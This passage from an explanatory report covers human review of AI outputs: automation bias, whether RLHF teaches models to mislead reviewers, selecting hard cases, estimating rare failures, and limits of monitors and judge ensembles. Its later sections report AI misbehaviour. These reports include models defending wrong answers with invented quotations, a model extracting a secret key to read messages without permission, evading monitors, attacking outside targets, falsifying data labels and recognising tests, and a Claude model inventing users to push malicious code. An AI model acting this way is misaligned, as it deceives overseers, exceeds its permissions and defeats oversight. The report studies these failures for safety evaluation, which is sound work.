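People with negative attitudes towards AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The team measured these attitudes in an earlier survey, which fewer than half of the participants had taken. It couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may differ in other ways that make them better reviewers. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better without them.

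The kind of error mattered much more than any of the three conditions. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the task's definitions. Only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods.

### Wrong answers that look right

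An early experiment suggested that RLHF can make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct judgements.

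| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on users' choices between chatbots | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming | Two easy tests for each program | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

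The paper gives the increases in approved wrong answers as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. The models' accuracy barely improved. With the reward model in the first row, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and ran slightly more tests, so reviewers hadn't become less careful. The programs had become harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests that reviewers wrote. In the reading task, the model had become better at supporting wrong answers with selected or invented quotations.

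*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that faults in the training caused much of this. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Training a language model this way can make its answers sound more convincing, but it can't teach the model to answer correctly.

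Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in the second row of the table, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but again left out the text that had been missing, it learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

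Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considers the limited information realistic, because people judging AI output under time pressure can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the models for the other two rows or repeat the human study. They found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts in the programming task, but didn't test how much this mattered.

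Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for judging how well the reviewers did. Even before RLHF, reviewers approved 41 to 47% of the model's wrong answers in the reading task and 30% of its wrong programs. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which are probably harder than average.

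The experiment also doesn't show how much the time limits contributed, because no group worked without them. They probably mattered in the reading task, since reviewers used the full three minutes and the answer key came from groups of people who had no time limit.

### When people get the hardest cases

Active selection and mixed pipelines usually send people cases that are difficult for a model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to testing what happens when people get these cases. Crowdworkers checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The rater's answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched that answer.

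| Sentences | AI accuracy | Accuracy of human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 1,638 with AI confidence above 62% | about 92% | about 82% |
| 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People did worse on the difficult sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell about three times as much. Using human verdicts for those 280 sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so the gain on new sentences may be slightly smaller.

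The increase in human error from about 18% to 29% is a substantial drawback for reward modelling. If the errors were random flips on near-even comparisons, each comparison would keep 41% of its information at the lower error rate and 18% at the higher one, using the discount derived earlier. A selected comparison would have to be about 2.3 times as informative as an ordinary one to make up for this.

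AI suggestions are also riskier on selected cases, because they are wrong more often. The AI's verdict was wrong for 40% of the 280 difficult sentences and only about 8% of the others. Suppose that seeing the verdict raises a reviewer's accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong. The average gain would be about 8 points on the easier sentences but only about 0.1 points on the difficult ones. Testing the interface on random examples would therefore overstate its benefit on the selected examples where it would be used.

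The actual effect could be worse, because people may rely on the AI more when they can't easily check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports this pattern.

None of these experiments directly tests how active selection affects reviewers. A direct test would give two groups the same difficult cases, but mix in easier cases for one group. It would also vary the time limit and whether people saw suggestions. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the 71.3% is the accuracy of a majority vote among people who worked through a mixture. Separate groups later saw only the 611 sentences with the lowest AI confidence. Unassisted individuals in these groups judged 69.3% of the 280 hardest sentences correctly, but that can't be compared with the accuracy of a majority vote. So it isn't known whether a long run of difficult cases makes people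 tired or more alert.

The effect of selecting harder sentences on labelling time is also unclear. Raters completed about 25 sentences per hour in the first round, which used the full mixture, and 14 in the second, which used only the harder sentences. But they completed only 13 per hour in a third round that used the full mixture, so difficulty may not explain the slowdown.

### Evidence, verdicts and critiques

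Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, with a separate group of about 72 people for each. The only kind that significantly improved overall accuracy showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which isn't a significant difference.

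When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% if the verdict was right but fell significantly if it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score didn't solve the problem. In another version, people saw an argument for each side, which neither misled nor helped them. Jain and colleagues suggest that there may have been too much text to read.

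Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people assisted with evidence judged the difficult sentences. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. By the third round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Showing people the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Developers therefore need to retest their interface as their labellers improve. Keeping experienced labellers may also help more than adding an AI assistant.

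In an early test of AI-written critiques, OpenAI trained language models to point out possible flaws in summaries instead of giving an overall verdict. PulseAugur's *OpenAI AI critiques boost human flaw detection in summaries*, a short news summary, reports that reviewers with critiques found 50% more flaws. On deliberately misleading summaries, their detection rate rose from 27% to 45%, so they still missed more than half the flaws. These figures don't include false alarms, which critiques could also increase by objecting to correct text.

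Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, OpenAI's later system for criticising code, did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. It is therefore unclear what a reviewer adds once the AI is the better critic. In the DeepMind experiment, people could still contribute because they judged only the cases where they were more accurate than the AI.

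AI critics also miss some kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed had all been made by deleting information from the papers. A reviewer who relied on such critiques might therefore overlook what an answer leaves out. Litvak didn't measure false alarms or include human reviewers.

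### Answering first, more time and expertise

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* also recorded their answers first. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists an independent first reading as a common feature of tested designs.

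Answering first doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The rankings of 65 students improved, but those of 26 got worse. Both groups gave the AI's influence higher ratings than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently couldn't tell whether its influence was good or bad. Developers should therefore keep both the first answer and the revised one. They can use the first answers to test the AI fairly and the revisions to see how strongly it influences people. Collecting both answers takes longer than asking people to confirm suggestions, but the suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues didn't save any time.

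Evidence on time limits is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and again two weeks later with AI advice. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a correct estimate became wrong after inaccurate advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the emissions experiment, taking longer was associated with higher accuracy in the regression, but the simple correlation was close to zero. Those participants chose their own pace, so neither result shows what would happen if developers gave everyone more time.

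Experts also accept wrong AI suggestions, but less often than novices do. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

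Training people to use AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which the control group received error-free AI advice and the other doctors received flawed advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower among the doctors who received flawed advice. The trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

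Other results are more encouraging and show that specialists can catch many AI errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms that either AI or another radiologist had read first. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists who worked with a language model made fewer errors overall in their assessments and usually noticed the model's invented details. The rate at which specialists catch AI errors seems to depend on how plausible the errors are and how the AI presents them.

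### False alarms and planted errors

*EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts flagged 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. The false alarm rate matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They rarely revised their own ratings, so noticing a problem often didn't lead to a change.

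These rates can be used to estimate when review is worth the trouble. Suppose reviewers of two-way comparisons had the same rates, and the developer reversed every label they flagged. If a fraction $q$ of the AI's labels are wrong, review corrects $0.44q$ of all labels and spoils $0.10(1-q)$. It improves the data only if

$$0.44q>0.10(1-q),$$

which means that more than 18.5% of the AI's labels must be wrong. If 10% are wrong, review raises the error rate to 14.6%. If 40% are wrong, as in the difficult DeepMind cases, review lowers it to 28.4%. Sending people the cases where AI often fails can therefore make even mediocre review worthwhile. But if those cases are so subtle that reviewers catch only 29% of the errors, the threshold rises to about 26%.

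Developers can estimate these rates for their own reviewers by mixing in items whose correct answers they already know. They need items with planted errors to measure detection, and correct items to measure false alarms. The estimates are rough unless there are many such items. With 50 planted errors, a measured detection rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. In the emissions task, reviewers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the rules to spot, so a test of only misspelt figures would have overstated how many errors they catch. For preference comparisons, a developer could plant pairs in which one answer contains a plausible false claim or omits an important warning, and match their difficulty to that of the pairs that the selection rule sends to people.

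## Human review where failures are rare and severe

A reward model can rank 99.99% of comparisons correctly and still prefer an answer that recommends a fatal dose. When one such failure matters more than thousands of ordinary mistakes, developers want reviewers to find failures before users do. They also want to know how many remain, which requires a different sample of outputs.

### Finding failures

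Suppose that 1 in 10,000 outputs is a severe failure and a developer can pay for 3,000 reviews. A random sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 failures on average. The chance that it contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{3000}\approx 26\%.$$

Suppose a classifier gives every output a risk score, and failures are 50 times as common among the outputs it flags as among outputs in general. A set of 3,000 flagged outputs would contain about 15 failures, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in a million. Reviewers who recognise only 70% of failures would still find about 10.

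The number of failures reviewers find is weak evidence of how many they never see. The table compares two classifiers on 10 million outputs, 1,000 of which are failures.

| Share of outputs flagged | Failures among flagged outputs | Failures elsewhere | Failures in 3,000 reviews of flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 500 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 950 | 15 |

With either classifier, failures are 50 times as common among flagged outputs as among all outputs, and reviewers see 15 of them. But the first classifier flags half of all failures and the second flags only 5%. Reviewing more flagged outputs will not reveal the failures a classifier misses, because their risk scores are too low to be flagged.

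*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. To collect more training examples, the researchers scored a large random sample of traffic with the latest classifier. From that sample, they chose some texts for labelling at random, some with a high score in one of the categories, and some with a score close to 50%.

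They compared this mixture with purely random selection. Each method started with the same 6,000 labelled examples from public data, then chose about 2,000 texts for labelling from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts chosen by active selection contained at least one kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Each category was 10 to 22 times as common in the actively selected texts. Hateful threats, for example, made up 0.67% of them and 0.03% of the random texts, or roughly 40 texts compared with 2 over the three rounds. Active selection also improved the classifier more in every category.

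Unlike the replay experiments described earlier, this one collected new labels for each method. Its result is also much clearer than most results for preference comparisons, probably because almost all random texts are harmless and easy to classify, so random selection wastes most of its labels. Random selection wastes fewer labels in preference comparisons because two random responses to an ordinary prompt usually differ enough for a comparison to be of some use.

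Coverage was still low. If 0.09% of the pool involved self-harm, as in the random samples, the pool held about 450 such texts, and one round of active selection would have picked about 37 of them. That is plenty to improve a classifier, but reviewers would not have read most of the cases.

### Estimating how often failures happen

A developer who finds no failures may want to conclude that they are rare. If the true rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ random reviews include no failure is $(1-r)^n$, or roughly $e^{-rn}$. This drops to 5% when $rn$ is about 3. After $n$ random reviews without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about

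$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 reviews the limit is 0.1%, ten times the true rate in the example. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews without a failure, and showing that they are rarer than 1 in a million takes 3 million.

These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch 70%, the limit after 3,000 reviews rises to about 0.14%. If they catch 31%, as people did with errors that violated the task's definitions in the emissions experiment, it rises to 0.32%. Having two people check each output would raise detection from 70% to 91% if they missed failures independently. But the same budget would then cover only 1,500 outputs, and the limit would be 0.22%, higher than the 0.14% from single reviews.

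A second reviewer is more useful for checking outputs that the first has flagged. The experts who reviewed ratings of teaching videos wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. At that rate, 3,000 random reviews would produce about 300 false alarms, and three times out of four they would find no real failure.

The $3/n$ limit doesn't apply to a selected sample. If reviewers find nothing wrong with the 3,000 riskiest outputs, the developer has learned about those outputs and has no guarantee about the rest. A selected sample can support an estimate of the overall rate only if every output had a known, non-zero chance of review. Each failure then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. With $N$ outputs, where output $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of review, the estimate is

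$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

If the 3,000 reviews are divided equally between the outputs the classifier flags (1% of the 10 million) and the rest, each flagged output has a 1.5% chance of review, so each failure found among them counts as about 67 failures. If reviewers find eight there and none elsewhere, the estimate is about 530 failures, roughly half the true number. About 7% of the time, the sample would include one of the 500 unflagged failures, which would count as 6,600 and push the estimate above 7,000.

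The estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. The upper limit is also worse than with random selection, because finding no failures in 1,500 unflagged outputs is compatible with a failure rate of 0.2% among the other 9.9 million. A risk score therefore greatly reduces the number of reviews needed to find failures, but hardly reduces the number needed to rule out failures that the score misses.

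Rare failures also complicate checks on the labellers. If 0.04% of texts involve self-harm, an annotator who marks everything as safe agrees with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time. Markov and colleagues therefore stopped relying on random audits of labels. For each category, they audited 10 texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the classifier had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. The first group reveals false alarms, and the second reveals undesired texts that the annotators missed. But an undesired text that the annotator labelled as safe and the classifier scored below 50% appears in neither group, so this audit can overstate how much the annotators catch.

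### Searching for failures deliberately

People can also try to create failures rather than wait for them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model added one sentence to a short excerpt from a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors labelled all the training and test data.

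The team blocked any continuation with an estimated risk above about 0.2%. At this threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but people rated the accepted ones almost as highly as unfiltered text. When it is easy to try again, a strict filter can therefore prevent many failures without human review of individual outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues' first classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious examples in a test set of 100,033. They then trained three more classifiers, adding examples that people had written to fool earlier versions, along with GPT-3's paraphrases of those examples. These classifiers missed 3, 2 and 2. At least two contractors had labelled every test example, so more than 200,000 human labels were not enough to tell the four classifiers apart. They describe using random sampling to measure classifiers this reliable as "very expensive".

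Deliberate attacks did show a difference between the classifiers. Contractors rewrote text until the classifier missed an injury. With software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, this took an average of 13 minutes against the first classifier and 26 against the last. Without the software, it took 20 and 44 minutes. The last classifier missed about 1 in 50,000 random examples, so a person reading one every 20 seconds would need about 280 hours on average to find a miss.

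The two methods find different failures, though. An attacker may write text that the language model would never produce, and the time needed to find a failure depends on who is attacking. The contractors' later successes tended to be ambiguous cases, while researchers on the team could still get descriptions of direct injuries past the classifier. A longer search time is therefore evidence of progress against the attackers who were timed, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

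Most of the examples that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues infer that these weaknesses predated the extra training. The large random test had given little sign of them.

### Errors that every model shares

When an ensemble chooses what people review, they see the outputs on which its members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this gives no warning of a mistake that all the members make. Suppose a response has true quality $q$, and judge $j$, which can be a reward model or a language model, gives it the score

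$$s_j=q+c+u_j.$$

Here $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is an error of judge $j$ alone. The difference between two judges' scores is $u_1-u_2$. The shared error cancels, so it causes no disagreement, however large it is.

Averaging the scores has the opposite effect. It reduces the individual errors and leaves the shared one untouched. With $J$ judges and independent errors,

$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

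Suppose one panel of five judges has a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1, while a second panel of five has no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 1. The second panel disagrees ten times as much (0.8 against 0.08), but the error variance of its average is about a fifth as large (0.2 against 1.02).

More calculation with the same scores can't separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. If the true quality were one point higher and the shared error one point lower, every judge would give the same score. Afrin and Shihab conclude that separating the two requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A person's judgement can provide that evidence, as long as the person doesn't make the same error.

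Adding judges helps less than the number suggests. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In tests by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another AI judge. Any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

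Ensembles still have some value. In another of the researchers' tests, using five judges instead of single judges to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points and made the scores of the picked answers less inflated. The mathematics problems also had an answer key. For open-ended prompts, the researchers tried two AI judges as reference standards, but the two sets of rankings had a correlation of −0.21, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal.

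A mixed pipeline that sends only doubtful labels to people would miss an error that the models share and make with confidence. Sending people some outputs at random gives them a chance to catch it, which is a strong reason to do so when a failure would be severe.

### What developers report about safety labels

Developers' recent accounts describe expert review mainly as a way to judge difficult cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Their work included writing ideal responses, rating responses for safety and advising on the general approach. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and AI graders scored more than 1,000 conversations in each area.

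| Area | Estimated share of messages | Responses in the expert comparison | Reduction in undesired responses from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5, rated by experts | Compliance of the previous and new GPT-5, rated by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.01% | 677 | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 630 | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 507 | 42% | 50% and 97% |

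The expert and AI results use different earlier models as their baseline, so the table doesn't show how closely the AI graders match the experts. The cases were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing difficult cases is sensible for a test meant to find weaknesses, because reviewers would have needed to read about 10,000 random messages to find one with signs of psychosis or mania, and a bad response to such a message is rarer still.

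These messages are also difficult to detect. Suppose an automatic detector catches 99% of messages that indicate a crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1 message in 10,000 indicates a crisis, only about 1% of the flagged messages are real cases. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detection system to a test for a rare disease.

Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors agreed on ordinary comparisons (72.6%). How often they would agree by chance depends on how many responses they approved. If each clinician approved half the responses, chance agreement would be 50%, but if each approved 80%, it would be 68%, and 71% would be hardly any better. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different professional views on how to help someone in crisis.

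Developers rely heavily on AI graders for routine safety testing. OpenAI states in the system card addendum for the update that language models graded the responses for disallowed content. Anthropic reports that, after the automated results for Claude Opus 4.7 were in, its internal policy experts read transcripts of extended conversations designed to draw out unsafe behaviour and noted strengths and weaknesses that the scores might not show.

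OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of how the model would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour for severity. It rated 34 tasks severe, compared with 73 for the previous model. In one of them, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without permission. No task received the highest rating, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such misbehaviour at about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor caught every case. But the card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, so the monitor may have missed some.

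The same card shows that finding no failures on one test implies little about another. When OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in difficult hacking exercises, Astra never attacked it. But in simulated exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

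Sample size matters as much as the choice of test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The previous model had done so in 36 of 100 runs. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing at least one falsification.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its test of health answers, is approaching a noise ceiling for leading models, at which scores can no longer distinguish real improvement from measurement error. It recommends a newer version based on the work of clinicians. Both versions can reward long answers, which have more chances to meet the grading criteria. On the newer version, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

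Developers disclose much less about the human labels used in training. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists material from "human trainers and researchers" among its data sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU rules, adds that the company and its vendors create data, in some cases with experienced professionals. It doesn't give the number of human labels or labellers, the rate of agreement, or the split between human and AI feedback. The announcement about sensitive conversations doesn't state how many of the clinicians' answers or ratings went into training, how many clinicians judged each response, or how many bad responses they are estimated to have missed. Outsiders can't use any of these results to set an upper limit on severe failures without knowing how likely such a failure was to be reviewed and how likely reviewers were to detect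 it.

### Expert attention and the reward for looking good

Experts should review selected examples because severe failures are rare. A psychiatrist who reads random chatbot messages will spend almost all of their time on unrelated topics such as recipes and homework. Markov and colleagues call active learning "a necessity" for rare content, and their figures support this: random selection would have supplied only a couple of examples of hateful threats. Experts can also notice a dangerous answer that every automated judge approves, but only if that answer is sent to them.

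The opposing concern is what happens once reviewers' approval becomes the training target. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, covers lectures in November 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences. Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In Field's account, they argued that RLHF is only a temporary fix because it rewards models for high scores and doesn't teach them to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude model that invented other users during a safety test to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

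That incident doesn't show that human approval in training caused the behaviour. But approval could hide failures even if a model never learned to deceive anyone. Suppose there are 100 failures per million outputs, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious failures and 10% of the subtle ones, and that each round of training eliminates the share they catch.

| Stage | Obvious failures per million | Subtle failures per million | All failures | Failures reviewers would catch |
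|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74 |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 2.3 |

Review reduces the number of failures that reviewers can see by 97% and the true number by 83%, so the reviewers' detection rate drops from 74% to 14%. An upper limit on failures that still assumed a 70% detection rate would be five times too low. Training could also make subtle failures more common if reviewers approve them, as may have happened in the disputed experiment in which people approved more wrong answers after RLHF.

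The two positions differ mainly on whether experts can recognise a severe failure when they see one. Ziegler and colleagues, whose project Christiano originally proposed, assumed that they could. That is reasonable for an injury in a short story, but much harder to defend for a long piece of code or an argument at the edge of a reviewer's knowledge. According to *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) summary of an interview, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

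Another weakness of staged tests is that AI systems can recognise them and adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, as Christiano warns in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models that handled the original tasks. Random reviews of real use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they find a failure only after it has happened.

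A developer can guard against part of the approval problem by keeping some expert reviews out of training and using them only for measurement. Otherwise the model learns to satisfy the same people who certify it. The developer also has to remeasure the reviewers' detection rate after each round by planting subtler failures. Where possible, reviewers should check that an output that looks right actually is, for example by running the code or looking up the recommended dose.
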